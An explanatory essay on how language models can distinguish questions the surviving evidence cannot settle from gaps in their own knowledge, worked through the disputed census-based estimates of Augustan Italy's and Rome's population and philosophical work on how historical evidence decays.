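# Teaching AI Models to Recognize Questions the Evidence Cannot Answer

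## Four reasons a question may go unanswered

Some questions have a true answer that nobody can recover because too little evidence survives. One example is the population of Italy under Augustus, the first Roman emperor. A definite number of people lived there on any given day. Officials held censuses and some of their totals survive, but historians disagree about who was counted. People ask language models both this kind of question and questions that any reference book would settle, and the two kinds call for different replies.

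Suppose a user asks a model how many people lived in Augustan Italy, and the model replies, "I don't know." The reply is true and better than an invented figure, but it doesn't tell the user whether to try a better model, go to a library, wait for new excavations or give up. It also leaves out most of what historians can say. When Scheidel (2007) writes in *Roman population size* that "we do not know", he means that even the order of magnitude is in dispute. The two main readings of the census differ on whether the Augustan totals already include women and children. The low count gives about 5.5 to 6.5 million people including slaves, and the high count gives about 15 to 17 million. A figure of one million fits neither. The University of St Andrews' *How should historians represent mathematically what we know*, a post about the population of the whole empire, likewise says nobody knows the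 number but denies that historians are in "complete ignorance". They have census data for some regions, figures from better documented periods and a fair idea of what ancient farms could produce.

What a fuller reply should contain depends on why the answer is missing, and there are four cases to tell apart.

In model ignorance, the record contains the answer but the model does not know it. Ancient sources report a total of 394,336 for the Roman census of 115/4 BCE. A model that cannot produce that number lacks something that Scheidel's survey prints, and the remedy is to look it up. (Whether medieval scribes copied the number correctly is a different question, and a harder one.)

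An open question is one that nobody can answer yet, though evidence that exists or could be obtained might settle it. For example, archaeologists could dig to find out how many graves lie in a cemetery they have located but not excavated, and anyone could learn tomorrow's temperature by waiting. A good reply names the investigation or the date that would provide the answer.

A question is unanswerable from the evidence when it has a true answer but the surviving evidence is not enough to decide between rival answers. The question about Augustan Italy is one example. Another, on present evidence, is what Julius Caesar ate for breakfast on the day of his murder, which comes from the philosopher Rescher's *The Reach of Ignorance* (2009). Rescher adds that such information could in theory still come to light, and he keeps the word "unknowable" for facts that nobody could possibly learn. "Unanswerable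 from the evidence" is a weaker label because it describes only the current record, and a new find could overturn it. Until then, the right reply reports what the evidence supports, which for Italy means both counts and the reason they differ.

A defective question has no single answer, because it is ambiguous, lacks a needed fact or assumes something false. In "What was the population of Rome?", "Rome" could mean the city or the empire. "How many citizins did Augustus count in 40 CE?" assumes that Augustus was alive then, but he died in 14 CE. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that the release date of the first Harry Potter film depends on the country, which the user may not have mentioned. They cite an earlier finding that ambiguities of this sort affect 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. The model should ask what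 the user meant or correct the false assumption.

One question can fall under several of these cases in turn. "What was the population of Rome?" first needs clarifying. If the user means the city, the model can then search for an answer. It makes sense to ask whether the evidence could ever supply one only after a decent search.

Model ignorance and lost evidence are the easiest pair to confuse, because both look the same to someone who has searched and found nothing. The *Code book* (2021) for Seshat, a databank that codes facts about past societies, allows a research assistant who studies a topic and finds no usable information to enter only "suspected unknown". The code "unknown" requires a specialist to confirm that gaps in the historical or archaeological record prevent an answer. "Nobody can tell from what survives" is a much larger claim than "I don't know", and making it responsibly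 takes more knowledge.

### When evidence leaves belief where it was

To say that evidence cannot choose between two answers needs a more exact meaning than that the matter is murky. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, provides one. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds state how much more probable one answer is than its rival before a piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior odds state the same thing afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under one answer, divided by how probable it is under the rival. For answers A and B and evidence E:

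P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the low count and the high count are the only two candidates, and a historian thinks the low count is twice as probable. The prior odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The historian then finds a passage in which a Roman author praises Italy's crowded towns. Authors write such things about both small and large populations, so say the chance of finding the passage is 0.28 if the low count is right and 0.30 if the high count is right. The ratio is 0.28 / 0.30, or about 0.93, which makes the posterior odds about 1.87 to 1. The historian's confidence in the low count falls from 67% to 65%.

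Suppose instead that the find is an official instruction to list women and children among the citizens. Such an instruction would be far more probable if the low count is right, say 0.30 against 0.03. That ratio of 10 raises the odds to 20 to 1, which puts confidence in the low count at 95%.

A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A second historian who began at 1 to 4 against the low count would still be at 1 to 4 after reading the passage, and the two historians would disagree as much as before. Underdetermination means that the available evidence as a whole fits two or more rival answers about equally well. The evidence has to be judged as a whole because weak items can add up. Ten independent finds with a ratio of 1.07 each would nearly double the odds, but ten authors who all copied one source count as a single find.

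A ratio near 1 means that any preference between the rival answers comes from something other than that evidence. One answer may still be more believable than another. According to Scheidel, the low count depends on a series of assumptions that ancient evidence can neither verify nor refute, so accepting them is a matter of judging probability. Those judgements can still strongly favour one answer. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a series on a history blog, describes the debate as "largely settled" at 4 to 5 million free persons. *Counting Romans* argues for a middle count and places the truth nearer the low figure than the high one. A model should report which way these judgements lean without implying that a surviving document has settled whom the officials of Augustus counted.

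It makes sense to assign probabilities even to a number that has been fixed for two thousand years if probability measures a degree of belief given the evidence. The St Andrews post recommends this reading to historians.

### Chance, ignorance and lost evidence

Machine-learning researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds, and neither fits the Roman case well. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) illustrate the aleatoric kind with a fair coin and tomorrow's temperature, which no amount of training data would make certain. Their epistemic example is the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, which GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, gave as 6 instead of 5. More training data on the point would correct that error. *Reliable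 and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise classes uncertainty as epistemic if further data can reduce it and aleatoric if no further information can.

The population of Augustan Italy was a definite number, so uncertainty about it is epistemic by definition, and *Epistemic uncertainty, subjective probability, and ancient history* (2019) treats it that way. The usual remedy, training on more data, would not resolve it. Even a model trained on every surviving ancient text and every modern article about them would at best end up where historians are, with census totals that can be read in more than one way. No existing text contains the missing information. Calling the uncertainty aleatoric because training cannot remove it would also be a mistake. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as in a coin toss, and chance is not the reason historians cannot tell whether Italy had 6 million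 or 16 million inhabitants.

The misfit affects how a model's uncertainty is labelled. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) wanted to label the points in a text where a small language model is unsure of the next word, and used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the larger model is confident, they count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model is also unsure, they call the uncertainty "aleatoric-like", and they acknowledge that this class includes cases where the larger model simply lacks the relevant information. A question about Roman Italy could fall into this class, alongside an unfinished sentence such as "Vänern is", which has many natural endings. But if the larger model had absorbed one popular estimate and gave it with confidence, the small model's justified uncertainty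 would be counted as a gap that training could fill.

Researchers do not agree on the definitions either. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two, which make opposite predictions. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if measured by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. A historian left with the low count and the high count is in roughly that position. Kirchhof and colleagues also revive an argument that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made about engineering in 2009, that the two labels only record which uncertainties someone still intends to reduce. They grant that the terms remain useful during training, for instance when choosing a model's next training examples. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division "too crude" for language models in general.

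Schemes designed for language models come closer, but they also lack a separate category for questions whose evidence has been lost. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) usefully separates what one model does not know from what no human knows. But it discusses the second class mainly through ambiguous and controversial questions, and it does not distinguish questions people may still answer from those they no longer can because the evidence is gone. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, argue that a bare refusal is inadequate because different causes call for different next steps. They use "data uncertainty" for questions that have no unique objective answer because of ambiguity or missing information, and say the model should respond by asking for clarification. It should use a tool such as web search in cases of "model uncertainty", where a unique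 answer exists but the model cannot reach it unaided.

Neither asking the user to clarify nor searching the web would settle the question about Augustan Italy. The user's question is already clear, and a search will return estimates, so a model that expects search to supply the answer may well pick one and stop. It is more useful to ask what would reduce the uncertainty. If the model simply doesn't know the answer, it needs a source that already exists. An open question needs time or fieldwork, and a defective question needs clarification from the user. If a question is unanswerable from the evidence, nothing now available will reduce the uncertainty.

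### Why a gap in the record need not show in an answer

A language model learns by predicting text. During training, it processes a huge amount of writing, split into words and parts of words, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the piece that came next. To answer a question, the model produces a probable next piece, adds it to the text and repeats.

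Sentences about birthdays contain dates, so a model trained to predict text can learn to put a date there whether or not it has seen the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. The researchers also proved a lower bound on such errors for models that have only been trained to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, such a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models mostly learn to express doubt later. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a study of a model trained only on Classical Chinese, attributes phrases like "I'm not sure about this" in modern chatbots to further training on human feedback, not to text prediction.

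The birthday is a case of model ignorance, where the training text offered too little, whereas for ancient populations it may offer too many answers. For the Roman Empire around the time of Augustus's death, the St Andrews post lists a first estimate of 54 million by the German historian Karl Julius Beloch, a later revision to between 70 and 80 million, and a modern figure of about 46 million. Writers repeat such numbers, often without the reasoning behind them, and a model trained on enough repetitions of one number may give it every time. An attentive user who got three different birthdays would be suspicious, but one who got the same population figure three times would not.

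## A worked case: the population of Rome and Roman Italy

The rival population estimates for Roman Italy all start from the same short list of census totals. Roman officials registered citizens every few years, and ancient writers copied some of the results into their histories. *The dynamics of life* (Hin 2009) lists each surviving total and quotes the writer who reports it. Scheidel counts 25 censuses with surviving totals between the early third century and the late second century BCE. The totals range from 137,000 to 395,000, and most lie between 242,000 and 337,000.

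A few entries are hard to believe. The total drops from 214,000 in 204/3 BCE to 143,704 ten years later, then climbs to 258,318 within another five years. No real population changes that fast, so either a scribe miscopied a numeral or the officials missed people. Historians can set such entries aside and still find a typical total of about 300,000, but the later totals are a more serious problem.

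| Year | Citizens reported |
|---|---|
| 115/4 BCE | 394,336 |
| 86/5 BCE | 463,000 |
| 70/69 BCE | 900,000 or 910,000 |
| 28 BCE | 4,063,000 |
| 8 BCE | 4,233,000 |
| 14 CE | 4,937,000 |
| 47 CE | 5,984,072 |

Between 70/69 and 28 BCE the total grew about four and a half times. Births alone could have produced that rise only if the population grew by more than 3.5% a year for four decades. *The Demography of Roman Italy* (2014), a review of Hin's later book, puts growth in other early societies at about 0.2% a year.

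Rome also made new citizens by freeing slaves and by granting citizenship to whole communities. It admitted its Italian allies after 89 BCE and Transpadane Gaul, the region north of the river Po, in 49 BCE. To test whether such grants could explain the rise, Scheidel starts from the roughly 400,000 citizens of 115/4 BCE and supposes, generously, that these newcomers outnumbered them four to one. That makes 2 million, so the citizen body would still have had to double by 28 BCE. The allies also gained citizenship before the census of 70/69, so their admission explains the later rise only if officials failed to register most of them in that census.

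So either the earlier officials missed a large share of the citizens, or the officials of Augustus began to include people whom their predecessors had left out. The Latin wording is little help. Livy, the historian behind many of the earlier totals, usually reports a number of *civium capita*, "heads of citizens", which could mean men, women or children. Augustus used nearly the same phrase in the *Res Gestae*, his account of his own achievements. That is some reason to think that the practice stayed the same, but he could easily have changed who was counted and kept the wording.

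### Three readings of the same totals

Karl Julius Beloch, in 1886, and later Peter Brunt took the republican totals to cover male citizens aged 17 and over, and the Augustan totals to cover all citizens, including women and children. Under this reading, called the low count, the 4,063,000 people counted in 28 BCE were nearly the whole citizen population. Scheidel allows for people the officials missed and estimates that Italy had 3.9 to 4.2 million citizens in that year and 4.4 to 4.8 million in 14 CE. Slaves and some free foreigners make up the rest of the 5.5 to 6.5 million people in Italy.

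Simple arithmetic shows why this reading is attractive. Model life tables, which show how many people of each age to expect at a given level of mortality, put men aged 17 and over at 30 to 31.5% of a population with a life expectancy of about 25 years. On the low count, the citizens of 28 BCE therefore included roughly 1.2 to 1.3 million adult men. That is only 34 to 41% more than the 910,000 of 70/69 BCE, and the grant of citizenship to Transpadane Gaul could account for most of the difference. If that region held a quarter of Italy's free people, admitting it would have increased the number of citizens by a third.

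The same arithmetic leaves almost no room for natural growth between 70/69 and 28 BCE, so supporters of the low count have to assume there was very little. They must also assume that Transpadane Gaul held no more than that quarter, that the Italian allies had outnumbered Roman citizens by less than two to one, and that the republican censuses were at least as accurate as the Augustan ones. Scheidel thinks none of these four assumptions can be checked against ancient evidence.

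No ancient source mentions the change in counting. Defenders of the low count reply that Augustus could have borrowed the practice from provincial censuses, and opponents answer that he was too conservative for such a change. Scheidel calls this exchange a matter of taste. He accepts that continuity is the simpler assumption, but the lack of any mention proves little because ancient histories of the period are thin.

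Tenney Frank, Elio Lo Cascio and Geoffrey Kron defend the high count, on which Augustus went on counting adult men. To find the number of citizens, divide the total by the share of adult men in the population:

4,063,000 / 0.315 ≈ 12.9 million

4,063,000 / 0.30 ≈ 13.5 million

The same division for 14 CE gives 15.7 to 16.5 million citizens, some of whom lived abroad. Lo Cascio's most recent estimate in Scheidel's survey places 13.5 to 14.5 million of them in Italy, and slaves raise the total to between 15 and 16 million. (The upper limit of 17 million given earlier comes from Scheidel's extension of Frank's assumptions to 14 CE.)

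Supporters of the high count do not have to assume an unrecorded change in practice, but they do have to assume strong natural growth in the late Republic, a much more populous Transpadane Gaul, and very poor registration before Augustus followed by very good registration under him. Suppose that the grant of 49 BCE doubled the number of citizens, which is a generous estimate, and that the population also grew by 0.2% a year. There must then have been almost 1.9 million adult male citizens in 70/69, and the officials registered about half of them.

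The census of 47 CE is another problem for the high count. If it too counted only men, the citizen body had grown by some 3 million people since 14 CE. Lo Cascio assumes that none of this growth took place in Italy, although by his own figures nearly nine-tenths of citizens had lived there. Scheidel finds this implausible and thinks that anyone who accepts the high count should expect Italy's population to have peaked at 17 or 18 million at least, and perhaps 20 million.

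Hin reached a middle count by asking what the officials wanted their lists for. A list of all adult men would have been poorly suited to recruitment, since Rome called up only the younger ones, and no better for taxation, since some property owners were women or children. In *Counting Romans* she therefore proposes that the republican totals covered men who were *sui iuris*, or legally independent, and that Augustus added legally independent women and minors. A man whose father was still alive did not normally qualify, however old he was. Two entries in Hin's list of totals fit this proposal. For 465 and 131/0 BCE, Livy's text and an ancient summary of it note that the total leaves out orphans and widows, which would be odd to mention if everyone knew that the officials published only the number of adult men.

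If about 40% of citizens were legally independent, each of them represents 2.5 citizens, and the total for 28 BCE implies about 10 million citizens. Hin treats that as a maximum because the historical circumstances she considers would all lower the multiplier. For example, if more fathers died, more children would be legally independent, so there would be fewer uncounted people for each counted one. According to the review of her book, her own estimate for 28 BCE is 6.7 million, or 8.2 million with slaves. Like Beloch and Brunt, she has to assume that Augustus changed the practice, although no surviving writer says so.

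| Reading | Whom the republican totals cover | Whom the Augustan totals cover | People in Italy, with slaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low count | Men aged 17 and over | All citizens | About 5.5 to 6.5 million |
| Middle count | Legally independent men | All legally independent citizens | About 8.2 million (28 BCE) |
| High count | Men aged 17 and over | Men aged 17 and over | About 15 to 16 million (14 CE) |

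Scheidel credits Michael Crawford with suggesting another possibility, that Rome enfranchised huge numbers of people outside Italy during the civil wars. Augustus could then have kept counting adult men without Italy being so crowded. As far as Scheidel knew in 2007, nobody had worked this out in detail, and he did not think the record could confirm what the suggestion implies about the provinces.

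### Evidence from outside the census

Since the census totals fit more than one reading, historians have looked for other evidence to decide between them. They usually describe the strength of that evidence in words rather than likelihood ratios, so any estimate of how strongly an item favors one reading is rough.

Lo Cascio's best argument for the high count is the size of Rome's army in 212 BCE, during the war with Hannibal. Scheidel calculates that the men in service made up 11.9% of all citizens, including women and children, if the low count is right, and 6.3 to 6.5% if the high count is right. Prussia reached 6 to 7% in 1760 and 1813, and Sweden reached 7.7% in 1709. The closest modern parallel to 11.9% is the Confederacy, where about 11% of the free population served between 1861 and 1865.

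Scheidel answers that Rome should be compared with Greek city-states, whose citizen militias also reached very high recruitment rates for short periods, and that slaves could keep the farms going. He concludes that recruitment under the Republic is largely neutral between the two counts. That seems slightly too strong, since he also concedes that the low count's peak rate "beggars belief". The argument favors the high count, but only slightly, because army size is only loosely related to population. Devereaux makes this point in *How Many People?*, the 2023 ACOUP post cited earlier, drawing on Michael Taylor's *Soldiers & Silver* (2020). The Seleucid Empire in the Near East could field perhaps 4 to 8% of its free adult men, while Rome approached 25% in a single year.

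Recruitment under the emperors, however, suggests a smaller population. Among legionaries whose origin is known, the share from Italy fell from 62% between 30 BCE and 41 CE to 22% between 69 and 117 CE. The legions offered a fairly well-paid career, so this decline is hard to explain if Italy was as crowded as the high count implies. Romans had also spent heavily on imported slaves for generations, which suggests that free labour was scarce. Neither fact gives a population figure, but both fit the low count better, and Scheidel gives them moderate weight.

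As counter-evidence, he cites the bitter conflicts over land in the late Republic, which are easier to explain if Italy was overcrowded. But the unrest ended under Augustus, when Italy would have been more crowded than ever if the high count is right. Scheidel calls this evidence inconclusive.

Lo Cascio also uses urbanization to argue against the low count. On one version of that count, almost 40% of Italians lived in cities, including the capital, which he considers too many for a pre-modern society. A larger rural population would bring the share down to a normal level. Scheidel doubts that there was a normal level. In classical Greece about half the population may have lived in the central towns, because many farmers lived there and walked to their fields. Rome drew its food from much of the Mediterranean coast, so the city's size shows little about how many people lived in Italy. It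 is also unclear whether the average Italian town had 3,000 inhabitants or three times as many. Even a firm answer would not show how many people lived in the countryside, so Scheidel leaves urbanization out of his assessment.

Estimates of carrying capacity, the number of people the land could feed, do not settle the question either. Italy could probably have supported the high count if we guess favourably about cultivated area, grain yields and fallowing, but less favourable guesses make the low count look more likely. Devereaux adds that few pre-modern populations came close to carrying capacity, so even an exact figure would only set an upper limit, and a limit above 16 million would be consistent with all three readings.

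Field survey is more informative. Archaeologists walk across farmland, collect the broken pottery on the surface, and classify each concentration as a farm, a villa or a village. They multiply the number of sites by an assumed number of residents per site. For the area within 50 km of Rome, Witcher's *Regional Field Survey and the Demography of Roman Italy* assumes two farms of 8 people and one villa of 25 people per square kilometre, which makes 41 people, or about 60 once towns are included. The same method gives only about 7 people per square kilometre in the Biferno valley, farther from Rome.

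No survey finds every site, so Witcher works out how many the surveyors must have missed for each population estimate to be right. A population of 6 or 7 million is plausible if they found about half the sites or more. A population of 14 million is plausible only if they found 10 to 20% on average, and just 2% of the farms in the Biferno valley. The missing families would also need to have bought very little pottery, or surveyors would have noticed more of them. A comparison with written sources for one Roman colony, Cosa, suggests that surveyors found 20 to 33% of the sites there, which is between the rates the two estimates require. But Cosa was a precarious new settlement, and Witcher expects a better rate near Rome, where people left more datable pottery.

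Scheidel used Witcher's figures for a wider zone around Rome and got a result less favourable to the low count. Witcher's preferred assumptions give 49 people per square kilometre of farmland in that zone, which matches the low count almost exactly if the surveyors found nearly every farm. If they missed half the farms, the figure rises to 63, and if they missed two-thirds, it rises to 77. The high count would require 100 to 120. Both scholars conclude that survey evidence cannot settle the question, because nobody can measure the share of sites that surveyors missed. Witcher thinks an intermediate population best explains the finds. The surveys provide moderate evidence against the high count but do little to distinguish the low count from an intermediate one.

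Comparison with medieval Italy favours an intermediate figure more clearly. Estimates for the mainland around 1300 run from 9 to 12 million. They are extrapolated from guesses about town sizes, but later populations are better known and limit how wrong the estimates can be. The low count falls well short of them even at its later peak of 7 or 8 million. Nearly all of the shortfall is in the north, which had perhaps 6 or 7 million people in 1300 but at most about 2.5 million on the low count. The high count has the opposite problem, since it gives the peninsula as many people as it had in the middle or late nineteenth century. Scheidel considers this kind of comparison the most serious challenge to both readings, and it led him to recommend reconsidering compromise figures. He also thinks Luuk de Ligt has made a strong case that Roman northern Italy really was as thinly settled as the low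 count implies.

### What coin hoards can show

Two years after his survey, Scheidel and the biologist Peter Turchin used buried coins to look for signs of population change. According to UConn Today's *Buried Coins May Help Solve Mystery of Ancient Roman Population* (2009), a university article about their work, much of Roman history would need rewriting if the high count were right. Their paper, *Coin hoards speak of population declines in Ancient Rome* (2009), starts from the observation that people hide valuables in violent times and usually dig them up again. A hoard stays in the ground if its owner dies or has to flee. The number of unrecovered hoards from each period can therefore serve as a measure of internal warfare.

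Turchin and Scheidel built a simple model of how instability affects population, fitted it to data from before 100 BCE, and used it to predict the population trend over the next century, a time of repeated civil wars. Italy's citizen population shrank over that century according to the low count and more than doubled according to the high count. The model predicted a decline, and they concluded that vigorous growth was "highly implausible".

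In *roman coin hoards and population size*, a post on a personal blog, Dienekes (2009) objects that hoards could have increased for other reasons. A larger population contains more people with coins to bury, and overcrowding might have produced more criminals to hide them from. Even if the hoards reflect war, the winners may have taken over the losers' property, and immigrants may have replaced the dead. The post tests none of these alternatives, but the last one concerns the weakest step in the argument.

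The hoards are evidence of civil wars that historians already knew about, so we should expect many hoards whichever count is right. They help decide between the counts only if war on this scale reliably shrinks a population, and the model's estimate of that relationship comes from an earlier, calmer period. Someone who trusts the relationship should shift considerably towards the low count, while someone who thinks immigration could have replaced the losses should shift very little. The study also compared decline with a doubling. Under Hin's middle count, the population grew by about a third over two centuries, so evidence against a doubling is much weaker evidence against that count.

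### The city of Rome

Historians disagree about the capital for similar reasons. Augustus reports in the *Res Gestae* that his gifts of money never went to fewer than 250,000 people and once went to 320,000. On another occasion he paid a little over 200,000 people who were then receiving free grain. Storey, in *The population of ancient Rome* (1997), explains how these numbers lead to the usual estimate. If the recipients were male heads of household, adding women, children, slaves, foreigners and others brings the city's population to between 750,000 and a million. As with the census, the result depends on who was included, and Augustus may have chosen the numbers to impress.

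Storey worked from houses instead. Archaeologists have uncovered about three-quarters of Pompeii and half of Ostia, Rome's port. He mapped both towns, filled in the unexcavated parts, and assumed 3 to 6 occupants for each apartment and 13 to 17 for each private house, including slaves. His estimates were 11,132 people for Pompeii, or 16,615 per square kilometre, and 21,874 for Ostia, or 31,700 per square kilometre. Rome's later city wall enclosed 13.86 square kilometres. That area would have held about 335,000 people at the average of the two densities, and about 440,000 at Ostia's density.

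A million people in the same space would mean about 72,000 per square kilometre. Storey compared this with 425 other pre-industrial cities and found that none reached even 54,112 per square kilometre, the density Rome would have had with 750,000 inhabitants. Between 1881 and 1951, roughly the same part of modern Rome never held more than about 472,000 people.

These comparisons make it very hard to accept that a million people lived inside the wall, but they count less against a million in and around Rome. Storey assumes there were no large, densely built suburbs beyond the wall, though he admits this is unclear. He allows that a million people might have lived across the city and its hinterland of about 2,500 square kilometres. Part of the dispute may therefore be about where the city ended. His estimate of 440,000 also depends on Ostia being a fair guide to the capital, and it is too low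 if Rome's apartment blocks were taller or more crowded than Ostia's. Scheidel, writing ten years later, still used 800,000 to a million for the city in 28 BCE.

### Where specialists stand now

In 2007 Scheidel called the high count the least persuasive option, but he also thought the low count would be very difficult to sustain if Roman Italy was at least as populous as medieval Italy. Books by Alessandro Launaro (2011) and de Ligt (2012) then combined the census with the growing number of field surveys, and Hin published the full version of her middle count in 2013. Ten years later Devereaux called the debate largely settled, writing that most scholars accept the low count because it gives the most sensible growth curve and agrees with the archaeology of settlement.

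That agreement carries some weight, but less than it would if the two kinds of evidence were independent. Devereaux explains that archaeologists use settlement data to interpret the census figures. Witcher had warned that they tend to treat the high and low counts as fixed points when they interpret their surveys. If surveyors use the census to estimate how many sites they missed, their results are weaker confirmation of the census.

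Estimates within the "low count" consensus also vary. Devereaux estimates that Italy had 4 to 5 million free people under the Republic and about 6 million free people by the early empire. The later figure is over a million higher than Scheidel's low count of free people and not far below Hin's 6.7 million. According to Devereaux, hardly anyone still thinks the population was 15 million. Italy's population under Augustus could have been nearer 6 million or nearer 8 million, depending largely on whether the "heads" in his record were all citizens or only the legally independent ones, and no surviving text defines the word.

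## Judging whether a question is closed for good or only for now

No surviving text explains whom the officials of Augustus counted, but a text that does could still turn up. A model faced with such a question has to judge whether existing evidence can settle it, and also whether better evidence is likely to appear. That takes four steps:

1. List the rival answers.
2. Work out what traces each answer would have left, and how those traces would differ.
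3. Ask whether such traces could have survived.
4. Find out whether anyone has looked for them, where, and by what methods.

In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, the philosopher Turner (2015) gives the easy case of whether it rained on a particular spot 3,000 years ago. Rain would have left wet ground and perhaps a fuller stream, both gone within days. Unless somebody nearby wrote down the weather, there is nothing to look for, and Turner thinks it perfectly safe to bet that science will never find out.

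In an unexcavated cemetery, by contrast, the graves are still there, and the question is unanswered only because nobody has dug. The Augustan census falls in between. If officials did start to list women and children, somebody must have told them to, and a record of that instruction might have survived, since Roman documents are occasionally found on bronze or in dry Egyptian soil. Historians have searched the texts found so far, so the question is closed for now, but nobody can show that it is closed for good.

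### How fast traces lose their value

A trace of the past can survive and still be useless as evidence. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, study how information about the past fades in systems that change partly by chance. In their simplest example, a system is always in either state 0 or state 1. The chance that it is in state 0 now is 0.96 if it was in state 0 in the past, but only 0.02 if it was in state 1. Observing state 0 today therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.96 / 0.02 = 48 in favour of a past state of 0. This is strong evidence by the threshold of 8 that Sober and Steel cite from the statistician Richard Royall, who suggested it as the line between strong and weak evidence.

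That example covers a single interval. To see what a longer wait does, suppose that a trait flips between two states at random, equally readily in either direction, at an average rate of r flips per century. After t centuries it will have flipped rt times on average. The present state matches the original one if the number of flips is even, which has a probability of (1 + e^(−2rt)) / 2. The probability of a mismatch is (1 − e^(−2rt)) / 2. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

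(1 + e^(−2rt)) / (1 − e^(−2rt))

| Average number of flips (rt) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the past state matches the present one, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 3 | 1.005 | 50.1% |

The likelihood ratio falls below Royall's benchmark of 8 once rt passes about 0.13, when the probability that the trait has flipped at all is still only about one in eight. By rt = 3, the trait is still observable but provides almost no evidence about its original state.

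A theorem that Sober and Steel discuss extends this to systems with any number of states. It applies if the chances of change stay constant, every state can eventually lead to every other, the system can stay in the same state from one step to the next, and its next state depends only on its present one. Under these conditions, the information the present carries about the past shrinks exponentially towards zero.

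Evidence is lost at different rates, so age alone doesn't show that a question is closed. A gold coin can lie in the ground for 2,000 years and hardly change, while a footprint on a beach lasts until the next tide. Some information never fades. Sober and Steel describe a population in which a trait spreads by chance until everyone has it or nobody does, with no mutation to undo the result. If everyone has the trait today, that favours a past share of 100% over a past share of 5% by at least 20 to 1, however much time has passed.

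Combining many descendants can also make up for the information lost in any one lineage. Suppose 100 lineages descend independently from one ancestor, with rt = 1 for each. One lineage gives a ratio of only 1.3. But if 57 lineages show one state and 43 show the other, which is roughly the expected split, the surplus of 14 gives a combined ratio of about 45. At rt = 3, it would typically take about 170,000 lineages to reach a ratio of 8.

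This works only if the lineages are independent. Sober and Steel also use the data processing inequality, which implies that the last item in a chain of copies cannot hold more information about the original than the copy before it. A hundred copies of one faulty manuscript therefore provide no more information about the original than that manuscript does.

### Do past events leave enough behind?

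Philosophers of science disagree about how often enough evidence survives to work out what happened in the past. Cleland (2013), in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun*, argues that most events leave many different effects, and that a small fraction of these is usually enough. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, lava and a crater, and geologists can infer that one occurred at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago without recovering all of its debris. Historical scientists should therefore list rival explanations and search for a "smoking gun", a find that makes one explanation clearly better than the others.

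Her main case is the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which killed off most dinosaurs. Before 1980, palaeontologists had considered climate change, volcanoes, disease, a nearby supernova and a meteorite as causes, and many suspected that nobody would ever know. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez, who were trying to work out how long a thin layer of sediment had taken to form, found unusually high levels of iridium in it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in many meteorites, and volcanoes can also bring it up from deeper in the Earth, so meteorites and volcanoes remained serious candidates. Researchers then found quartz grains in the layer with a pattern of fractures known only from meteor craters and nuclear explosion sites, and most geologists accepted that a huge meteorite had struck. Palaeontologists accepted that it had caused the extinction only later,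 after closer study of the fossils on either side of the layer.

This case supports Cleland well, but an impact that spread debris over the whole planet should leave more traces than are needed to identify it. Her principle is less helpful with quantities. Field surveys could not settle the size of Roman Italy's population because 6 million people and 14 million people leave the same kinds of trace in different amounts.

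Turner had already objected, in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005), that investigators may be unable to choose between rival accounts of an event even when it has had plenty of effects, because some processes erase the detail in question. A ball dropped from the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it started, so its final position reveals nothing about where that was. Turner calls a problem locally underdetermined if the rivals are tied on the available evidence and on virtues such as simplicity, and if background knowledge gives some reason to think the tie will last.

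He gave the colours of dinosaurs as an example, predicting that scientists would probably never determine them. The prediction failed within a few years. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, tiny structures that contain pigment. The shape and packing of melanosomes are related to colour in living birds, so researchers could use them to infer colour from fossils. By 2010 they had inferred reddish-brown stripes on the tail of one feathered dinosaur and a reddish-brown crown on another.

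Scientists had known about fossil feathers since 1861, but nobody had thought to look for melanosomes in them. The idea came from fossil squid ink. Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs*, a first-person account of the discovery, describes granules in 200-million-year-old ink that looked just like modern pigment. Vinther told The Scientist that when he first presented the idea, "everyone thought I was just going off on a whim".

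Looking back, Turner separates two bets that he had treated as one: that current methods will not settle a question, and that no future method will. The first would have been right, since nobody has ever determined a dinosaur's colour by the methods available before 2008, but the second was wrong. Calling a question "unanswerable from the evidence" makes only the first bet. Adding "and nobody will ever know" also makes the second, which needs a stronger reason.

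Sometimes we know of a specific process that destroyed the information needed to answer a question, which is a much better reason for pessimism than a lack of results. For example, Turner still thinks it safe to bet that nobody will learn exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid hit. Only a tiny share of any species fossilizes, so the fossil record does not contain the number.

Researchers can test what survives fossilisation. McNamara and colleagues, whose work Turner describes, imitated the process by putting feathers under high temperature and pressure, and found that the melanosomes shrank. Experiments like this are more informative about a particular question than general arguments for optimism or pessimism, which Turner now advises against.

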